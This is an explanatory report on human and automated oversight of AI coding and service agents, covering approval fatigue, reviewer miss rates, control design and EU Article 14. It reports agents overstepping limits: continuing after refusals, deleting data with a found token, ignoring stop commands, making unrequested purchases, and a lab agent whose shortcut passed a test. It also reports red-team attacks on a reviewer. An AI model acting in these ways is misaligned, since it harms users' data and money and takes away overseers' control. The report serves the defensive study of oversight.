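Approving one step at a time also gives a person little control over the agent's overall direction. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from an agent that was fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued with another method, and the practitioner could not tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. Each refusal blocked only one command, even if the practitioner meant to reject the whole approach.

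### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Each of the 1,053 testers in the study described earlier saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer.

Anthropic published the two totals and the number of cases in which the tester and the reviewer disagreed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
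|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer stopped 89%. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers were a weak second check on the commands that the reviewer missed, refusing about 5% of them, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

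Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Anthropic did not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group late in a session, which would explain part of the decline.

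One reason to be cautious about the 13.6% is Anthropic's commercial interest in its new default. However, an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, and with a sample this large, chance alone would move the result by only about two percentage points either way.

A more serious objection is that the testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual. The study shows that people can miss an obviously dangerous command at a very high rate, but the 86% figure may not apply to developers at work.

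Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the reviewer refused in this study, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison was persuaded that automated review is better than constant approval by a person, but pointed out that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among customer sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The comparison has two limitations: a model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The result is consistent with the tester study but cannot establish that manual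 approval caused the difference.

People did much better in the simulated day of 18 actions described earlier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 34 participants who decided on every action refused 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. They had only 18 decisions, in plain language, and seven of the actions went too far, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. A coding agent's user may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one. We can't tell from the study which of these differences mattered most. Even under these favourable conditions, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet without having been asked to.

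### Does scrutiny fade in real work?

Public code projects offer evidence that does not come from a company selling agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents and who together had written 11,429 reviews over seven months.

The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, and 28% approved less often. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers think the code waited longer in a queue and then received less attention.

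Better code from the agents could also explain much of this pattern, because good code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues argue against that explanation, noting that the pull requests did not get smaller and that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. They also found that approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. But they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so they cannot separate growing carelessness from justified trust.

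Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved only 42%. Someone reviewing a pull request sees finished work, can take hours over it and often has to answer to other contributors, whereas someone answering an approval prompt sees one command while the agent waits. The high approval rate for prompts is therefore a poor guide to how people treat agents' work in general.

### What researchers knew before agents

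Much of this would have been familiar to people who studied factories and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants where machines did the routine work and a person watched for trouble. Designers automated what they knew how to automate and left the operator with the rest, including rare, difficult emergencies. The operator then had to handle these emergencies with less practice than before.

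Bainbridge cited experiments on attention which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge also argued that if a company had installed a machine because it made decisions faster or better than people, the operator could not check each decision in real time and could only judge whether the results seemed acceptable. Similarly, developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they checked test results instead of reading the code.

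Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, makes this worse. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flying task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. People with the computer missed events that it failed to point out, even though the instruments showed them. They also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better in the monitoring part of the task.

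An agent can lead a developer into both kinds of error. A developer who sees no warning may assume there is no problem, as participants did with defects that passed the tests. A developer may also accept a confident summary that the code contradicts. Approval prompts differ slightly, because an agent that requests approval is not always advising that the action is safe. People may approve the request because they trust the agent, don't understand the command, or want to get on with their work. More training about automation bias would address only the first reason.

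People who only monitor can also lose track of what is happening, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which a computer recommended or made the decisions. After the computer failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to it decided more slowly than those who had kept more control, and they had understood the situation less well. The researchers thought this was mainly because people had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to taking control.

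Some developers describe something similar with agents. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a small change, such as a different font size, took a long time because somebody first had to work out how the agent's code was organised. This is a single recollection, and any programmer can have the same trouble with a colleague's code. But if an agent goes wrong halfway through a long repair, its supervisor may need to understand the code within minutes.

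### Evidence on lost skill

A supervisor who loses track of one job can catch up by reading, but losing the ability to do that kind of job is harder to reverse. The best-known recent evidence of such skill loss is the Polish endoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28% to 22% after their centres introduced it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, puts the 95% confidence interval for the fall at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and calls the finding an early signal.

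These doctors still carried out each examination themselves, with help reading the image, so they were not supervising an agent. A developer who delegates a whole programming job gets less practice than they did, so any loss of skill could be greater. But spotting a growth is a narrower, more visual skill than judging whether a design will work, and a developer who reviews a lot of code still gets some practice. Developers who supervise agents may also lose skill, though probably not by the same amount.

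For agents, the evidence so far is mostly self-reported. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. A proper test would measure how well developers find faults without an agent, before and after months of delegating, and compare them with similar developers who had kept writing code.

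### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that a person who supervises agents gets fewer chances to practise the work, loses track of what is happening, and tires of requests that are nearly always harmless, and so approves more of them with less thought. If developers train later agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident plans and summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken scrutiny further.

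The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People approve harmful steps without enough checking | Direct, from Anthropic's tester study and the simulated day | Experiments on automation bias |
| Scrutiny declines with repetition | Suggestive: the decline within testers' sessions and the trend in code reviews | Research on attention during long periods of monitoring |
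| Supervisors lose track of the work | Mainly developers' own accounts | The navigation experiment |
| Supervisors lose the skill to judge the work | Mainly users' own accounts | The endoscopy study |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | None that demonstrates the whole loop | Users' preference for chatbots that agree with them |

The claim also combines two causes that call for different responses. Answering prompts all day may exhaust a person's attention, but a night's sleep could restore much of it. Skill declines because the agent does work the person used to do, so it would decline even if the person never saw a prompt. Removing every approval prompt might therefore relieve the fatigue without slowing the loss of skill.

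Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues partly supports both sides. People with more experience of agents did no better at resolving hidden defects, which suggests that use alone does not teach people to supervise. But the share of defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice with the tasks may have helped too. If the feedback made the difference, people can adapt when told what they missed, but they seldom get such feedback at work.

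Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem, but point out that explanations require attention, which is already scarce, and can increase trust in a wrong answer. The display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had roughly this effect on trust when people missed errors. Tools also cannot help much if an employer rewards people only for approving work quickly.

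Better alignment would not remove the need for human oversight, contrary to the last objection, because even a perfectly aligned agent could misunderstand a vague request. It could guess wrongly which branches a user meant by "clean up old branches", and only someone who knows what the user wanted and is still paying attention could correct it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet shown that better alignment makes oversight unnecessary, and that agents trained on people's approval will inherit the approvers' weaknesses.

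## Which actions should a person decide, and which controls does that person need?

A company can use its supervisors' limited attention better by choosing in advance which actions a person should decide, and by adding controls that still work when that person misses something.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would still review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, that reach outside the organisation, or that the system has low confidence about. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Each company still has to work out which of its agent's actions are higher-impact or uncertain.

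### Rating the agent's actions

Nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might take, but a company can list what each of the agent's tools can do. It can then ask four questions about each action:

- How much harm would it do if it were wrong?
- Can someone undo it, and for how long?
- Who would it affect?
- How clearly has someone authorised it?

Depending on the answers, the company can allow the action, allow it with a way to undo it, send it to an automated reviewer, ask a person, or forbid it. An action that isn't on the list should go to a person until someone has rated it.

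Past incidents make these ratings more realistic. PocketOS might have rated deleting a storage volume as reversible, which was true on its hosting company's website but not through the programming interface that the agent used.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, pay refunds and update customer records. Its list might look like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Who is affected? | Is it clearly authorised? | Treatment |
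|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order of the customer who wrote in | Low | Nothing to undo | That customer | Yes | Allow |
| Change that customer's delivery address | A lost parcel | Yes, until dispatch | That customer | Yes, if the customer is logged in | Allow, and keep the old address |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card under a clear rule | A small loss | Yes, if the shop holds payments for an hour | The shop | Yes | Allow, with a one-hour hold |
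| Refund up to £250 where the rule is unclear or the amount is over £50 | A moderate loss | Yes, during the hold | The shop | Partly | Automated reviewer |
| Refund over £250, or any refund to a different card | A large loss or fraud | Rarely | The shop and perhaps the real customer | No | Ask a person |
| Merge two records that seem to belong to one customer | One customer sees another's data | With difficulty | Two customers | No, the agent inferred the match | Ask a person |
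| Delete one customer's record at their request | Lost order history | Yes, for 30 days | That customer | Yes, after an identity check | Automated reviewer, with a 30-day delay |
| Delete or export records in bulk | Severe | Not completely | Every customer | No customer could authorise it | Forbid |
| Raise its own refund limit | Severe | Not reliably | The shop | Never | Forbid |

A technical change can alter how an action should be handled. Because the shop's database waits 30 days before erasing records, a person doesn't have to check each deletion; they would if the database erased records immediately. Forbidding an action means giving the agent no tool or permission for it.

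The shop also has to watch totals. An agent that wrongly pays forty refunds of £49 never crosses the £50 threshold, but the shop loses nearly £2,000. Seymour Cash's refunds in Anthropic's vending business added up in the same way.

Claude Code already sorts actions in roughly this way. In the automatic mode that Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, since developers can review and reverse those edits. Most other commands go to the automated reviewer. Anthropic has since added actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

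Automatic mode also sets aside any user rule that allows every Python command, because a Python program can do almost anything. "Update the database" would be a poor entry in the shop's list because it also covers too many different actions.

### When is it worth asking a person?

Asking a person makes financial sense if

chance that the action is wrong × loss if it is × share of wrong actions the person catches > cost of asking

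Suppose 2% of £40 refunds are wrong and an employee who checks every refund catches 60% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which people refused excessive actions in the simulated day of 18 decisions. Each check then saves an average of 48p. If a check takes two minutes of an employee's time at £20 an hour, it costs 67p, so the shop loses money by requiring these checks.

For a £400 refund to a new card, with a 5% chance of being wrong, the same check saves £12. If the employee catches only 13.6% of the wrong refunds, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the saving falls to £2.72. The check still pays for itself, but most of the expected £20 loss remains, so the shop would gain more from holding the payment or improving the check. (This calculation suits refunds better than a leak of customers' data, because much of the harm from a leak falls on people outside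 the company.)

### Stating what the agent may change

Authorisation can change while everything else about an action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a refund that an agent is allowed to pay while a delegation is active but not after someone revokes it. The shop's software therefore has to check authorisation when the agent acts, not just when the job begins.

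*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines authorisation in a way that software can apply. Each task has a set of things the agent may modify, such as particular jobs, services or branches, and an action is authorised if everything it explicitly names is in that set. The paper's main finding is that automated checking improves when this scope is explicit.

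If a customer asks the shop's agent to "refund the late ones", the agent could list three late orders and ask the customer to confirm them. The payment software would then block a refund for any other order. The customer answers one question in ordinary language, and nobody has to guess later what the request covered. The same approach would have helped with "clean up old branches", if the list showed which branches were shared with colleagues.

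### Controls that work when nobody is watching

Some controls limit the damage even if the agent, the automated reviewer and the person all make a mistake:

| Control | How it works | A failure it could have limited | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's account reaches only the data and functions that the job requires. | Kiro used an engineer's broad access and took down a cloud service. | Mistakes within the permitted area |
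| Separate credentials | The agent has its own passwords, different ones for test and live systems, and cannot read anyone else's. | The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. | Someone giving the agent the wrong password |
| Delayed deletion | The storage system hides deleted data for some days before erasing it. | Claude Cowork removed a folder with 15 years of photographs. | Leaks, payments and sent messages |
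| Tested backups | Staff keep copies beyond the agent's reach and practise restoring them. | Claude Code erased a course website's live database. | Loss of changes made since the last copy |
| Spending limits | The payment system refuses anything above a set amount per purchase or per day. | Operator bought eggs when the user had only asked it to find them. | Bad purchases below the limit |
| A stop that works | Staff can cut off the agent's access without the model's cooperation. | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop. | Harm done before anyone reacts |

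The agent must not be able to bypass or change these controls. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, so a deletion delay is safer if the storage system enforces it than if it depends on the command the agent uses. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to shorten the delay or delete the backups. Replit's separation of test and live databases follows the same principle, because protecting live data no longer depends on the agent keeping track of which data it may change.

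A backup is useful only if staff can restore it in time. Once a quarter, the shop could practise rebuilding its database on a spare machine, time the work and check that recent orders are there. If it makes copies at midnight and the agent destroys the database at 5 p.m., the restored copy will be missing 17 hours of orders. The shop might decide it needs hourly copies, or a separate log from which it can reconstruct the day's orders.

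Developers also limit damage by running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to other systems. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did this because they could never be sure how an agent would behave. But Anthropic points out that a sandbox takes work to maintain, because developers have to configure each new capability, and that a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation.

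### What happens after someone presses stop

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency switches and reversals may not work well for agents, partly because agents can act faster than people can follow and some actions can't be undone. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a stop button would not have helped. A stop button is more useful against a long series of small actions, such as the email deletions.

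Stopping the program may also leave work half done. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore distinguishes between stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to a tool and reversing actions still waiting to take effect. If the shop's agent starts paying the wrong customers, staff would first revoke its access to the payment system, then cancel the refunds still in their one-hour hold, and then check the payments already sent against the customer records.

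Restarting the agent creates another risk, because the agent may not know which payments went through. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University, in their work on long-running agents, cite a test, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In another test, LIMBO, giving every change a unique identifier reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. A payment system can refuse a second request with the same identifier. The shop's software should take that identifier from the order and the approved refund, because the model may word its second request differently.

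### Which controls catch which errors

The Villanova researchers also asked which controls could have caught the error behind each of their 95 failed runs. More than one control could apply to the same run:

| Control | Could have caught the error | Was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent model that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Goals, limits and success criteria fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
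| Checking the agent's assumptions against the actual system before it acts | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule that ends a run when it stops making progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | None |
| Automatic rules about permitted actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 runs |

Human review could have caught a third of the errors, but each time another control would have addressed the error more directly. For example, a rule against storing facts without a source would stop an agent from inventing a result and then relying on it. A similar rule could require the refund agent to link the claim "the customer returned the goods" to a warehouse record and check that nobody had already paid the refund.

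Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Database backups are still valuable because they recover the customer's data rather than the agent's earlier plan.

A language model judged which controls could have worked, and the researchers did not rerun the agents to test those judgements. Most of the tasks were answering questions or programming in isolated environments, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The results are therefore better evidence about faulty reasoning than about deletions or payments. The 33% for human review is what a reviewer could have caught, and a tired reviewer would catch less.

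### What an automated reviewer catches and misses

Claude Code's automated reviewer works in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one rechecks whatever the quick check flagged. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot affect its decision. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier actions, so if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

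In March 2026, Anthropic reported the reviewer's results on real data: 10,000 actions by its staff's agents and 52 cases of overstepping. The complete system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the oversteps. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps.

To see what these rates mean in practice, assume that ten of every 10,000 actions overstep:

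| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Oversteps stopped | About 9 | About 8 |
| Oversteps let through | About 1 | About 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 850 | About 40 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | About 1 in 90 | About 1 in 6 |

The second stage misses about one more real problem but raises roughly 800 fewer false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on the actions being checked. A developer who can restore a file would probably accept it, but a bank might not for large transfers.

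The share of justified blocks also depends on how common oversteps are. About one block in 50 is justified if one action in 10,000 oversteps, and about two in three are if 100 in 10,000 do. A company therefore can't judge its reviewer by counting blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but many of those blocks may have been false alarms.

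With about nine misses in only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, even if the cases were typical.

A false alarm in Claude Code usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer method. In other products, it might delay a customer's legitimate refund. *Same Operation, Different Permission* warns that users who meet repeated false refusals may switch off the check or grant the agent broader permissions, which removes the protection.

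Reviewers can improve when they have more information about what an action would affect. After the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's reviewer with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a new set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is evidence that context helps, but a miss rate on artificial attacks can't replace the 17% miss rate on real oversteps.

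The automated reviewer looks better in the later comparison of flagged customer sessions, where serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of its sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Serious harm meant anything about as bad as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. But nobody randomly assigned users to the two modes, and Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it had flagged in each. If its systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the share with serious harm would look lower there.

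Adding a second automated reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two reviewers that both rely on a customer's unsupported claim will probably make the same mistake. A study of payment approvals, cited by the Villanova researchers, compared two ways of combining several monitors. Counting independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule based on counting the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For a refund, a second reviewer that checks the warehouse's records would be more useful than one that rereads the customer's email.

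Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But its testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so reviewers need better conditions than a stream of approval prompts provides.

### Asking less often and showing more

A company can start by working out how many decisions its staff can make properly. If a refund takes three minutes to check, one employee can check 100 in five hours. If the agent sends 250 in that time, the employee has only 72 seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers.

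Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite a study, READY, that compared two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 jobs. The system that needed less review may have been better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful. A company that compares agents should measure how much review each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

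Reviewing a plan takes fewer decisions than approving each step, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. For example, an employee might rightly approve a plan to refund a damaged £24 lamp, but the agent might then enter 24000 in a field measured in pence and refund £240. A rule capping refunds at the original payment would catch this without asking anyone.

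When the shop does need a person to decide, it should show them what the action would do. "Pay £240 to a new card for an order that cost £24" is much easier to judge than the command that carries it out. The payment system should supply those facts, because the agent's description could repeat the agent's mistake. The employee should also be able to change the amount. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for a simple confirmation or return control to the person, who can alter the details or add information before the action proceeds.

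### What a biology laboratory noticed

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can't intervene in time unless they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the products they observed, builders focused more on intervention than on knowledge and visibility, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. In one example they cite, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

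The researchers also observed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents on tasks similar to its ordinary work. In one task, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged those figures, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The team noticed the problem only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

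Another task was to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the primer, began with a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines didn't alternate, Ryo could see that something was wrong without reading the whole log.

However, the graph could not reveal every error. One programming language numbers the first video frame 0 and another numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbers, every label is attached to the wrong frame, but the graph still looks plausible. A company should therefore ask its experts which few signs would expose the errors that matter most, and use automatic tests for errors that people can't see. For refunds, a useful sign might be the original payment shown beside the proposed refund.

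Detailed instructions can prevent some mistakes but take work to write. The laboratory's scientists debated how much of the scientific method to include in their requests. An agent given too little guidance could make poor assumptions, but if they wrote too much, they would have done most of the thinking themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a short request than with a detailed one, but the detailed request cost more to run.

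The fieldwork shows what useful checks can look like, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch. The scientists examined test runs after the agents had finished, with more time than most supervisors have. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar and the position paper with Mitchell, so the three works' similar conclusions don't independently confirm one another.

### Pauses, rotation and planted cases

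Mitchell and colleagues collected many ways to keep supervisors attentive. One is to have supervisors record their own decision before they see the agent's. A refund reviewer could read the complaint, write down £24 and only then see that the agent had proposed £240. Another is to ask supervisors questions at important moments, such as what assumption their approval depends on. Both methods take time, so they make sense for the few decisions that could do serious harm.

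Organisations can also rotate reviewers between tasks, require breaks and give reviewers some cases to decide without AI. Deciding cases themselves may help reviewers keep the skill they need to judge the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate reviewers from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. An employee whose bonus depends on closing refund requests quickly has a reason to check them less carefully.

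Passi and Singh add that reviewers need authority and paid time. Organisations should decide beforehand who can stop an agent, revoke its passwords or order it to repeat the work. Otherwise, an employee may see a problem and have no power to act.

A company can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. The shop might add one false refund a day to an employee's queue and have software block the payment if the employee approves it. Suppose that after 20 working days the employee has caught 12 of the 20. The best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. To detect a modest improvement, the shop would need results from several months or several employees.

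Planted cases, like the staged failures used to test a monitor, cover only mistakes that someone has thought of, and employees may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results in performance evaluations. Reviewers will probably cooperate more if a company responds to missed cases with breaks or a redesigned screen rather than punishment.

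The evidence for most of these remedies is incomplete:

| Remedy | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking less often | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. | A trial that randomly varies the number of prompts |
| Reviewing plans | Users reject 39% of plans but 3% of approval prompts. | Evidence that they reject the dangerous plans |
| Showing consequences | With a clearer display, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. | A display that improves accuracy |
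| Deliberate pauses | Experiments with other AI systems reduced overreliance, though users may dislike such designs. | Trials over weeks of supervising agents |
| Rotation and breaks | Older research found that attention falls during long periods of monitoring. | Suitable working periods for people who review agents |
| Planted cases | They measure directly what reviewers miss. | Evidence that they help people catch real errors |

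Mitchell and colleagues argue for using several remedies together but do not test the combination. A company that adopts any of these remedies should measure its effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends recording how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how demanding the work is and whether they recover from the failure, none of which can be determined from the number of approval prompts.

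### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This and the Act's other main requirements for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set those dates, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

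The shop's refund agent would probably not be a high-risk system, but an agent that screens job applicants would be. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

| What overseers must be able to do | What the evidence from agents suggests |
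|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | This is difficult during long runs. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. |
| Remain aware that they may rely on it too much | Training can teach this, but awareness may not make people check more carefully. |
| Interpret its output correctly | People often fail. In the Python experiment, they left 61% of the hidden defects unfixed. |
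| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | This is realistic if they have the authority and the action is still reversible. |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | This depends mainly on the design. The OpenClaw agent continued despite stop commands. |

The evidence supports the last two abilities more than the first three. A provider can build a delay, an undo function and a reliable stop, and then test whether they work, but it can't make someone understand thousands of actions a day. Article 14 partly allows for this by accepting both measures built into the system and measures for the organisation that uses it. However, it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide every required function and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes.

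For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes:

chance that both miss an error = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it when the first has

If two reviewers each miss 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of false matches will get past both. If the second reviewer misses 80% of the false matches that the first missed, perhaps because both looked at the same misleading photograph, 32% will get past both. Requiring a second signature would then prevent far fewer errors than whoever wrote the rule might expect, and the organisation could discover this only by testing the two reviewers together.

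## When does a good record justify less supervision?

Suppose an employee has checked all 300 refunds that the online shop's agent has handled and found no serious errors. The manager now wants fewer refunds checked. Whether 300 is enough depends on how common serious errors could still be, how many the employee would have noticed, and how much harm one could cause.

### What a run of successes proves

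If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier calculation about tests and rare failures. By the usual 95% standard, a failure rate is implausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that is still plausible therefore satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

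p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs this upper bound is about 1%, so the agent could still be getting one refund in 100 seriously wrong. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. At 200 refunds a week, that would take nearly three years, and the shop will probably have replaced the model by then. Anthropic's vending business used three models in 2025.

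### When reviewers miss failures

A record can look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If reviewers catch a fraction d of them, the chance that a run fails and someone notices is p × d. The bound then applies to that product, which gives

p ≈ 3/(nd)

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's employee were no better at catching bad refunds, the agent could plausibly still fail in about 7% of runs, even after 300 that looked clean. This is only an illustration, because the testers were deciding whether to approve coding commands, and comparing a refund with the original payment may be much easier.

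| Apparently clean runs | Bound if reviewers catch every failure | If they catch 60% | If they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% | 0.07% |

The shop can estimate its own detection rate, d, by planting false refunds in the employee's queue. Improving detection often lowers the bound faster than extending the record. Raising d from 13.6% to 60% has the same effect as collecting more than four times as many clean runs.

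Because d varies with the kind of failure, the shop should calculate a separate bound for each kind. Customers will usually complain about a missing refund but may not report one that is too large.

### When another check stops paying for itself

As before, a check is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss on average. After n checks that found nothing, the chance of an error multiplied by the share caught is at most about 3/n. One more check therefore saves, on average, at most about

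3 × loss / n

For a £50 refund and 300 clean checks, that is 50p. A two-minute check costs 67p, so the manager can reasonably stop checking every small refund. Larger losses require a much longer record:

| Loss from one wrong action | Clean checks needed before a 67p check stops paying | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 225 | Just over a week |
| £400 | 1,800 | 9 weeks |
| £20,000 | 90,000 | Nearly 9 years |

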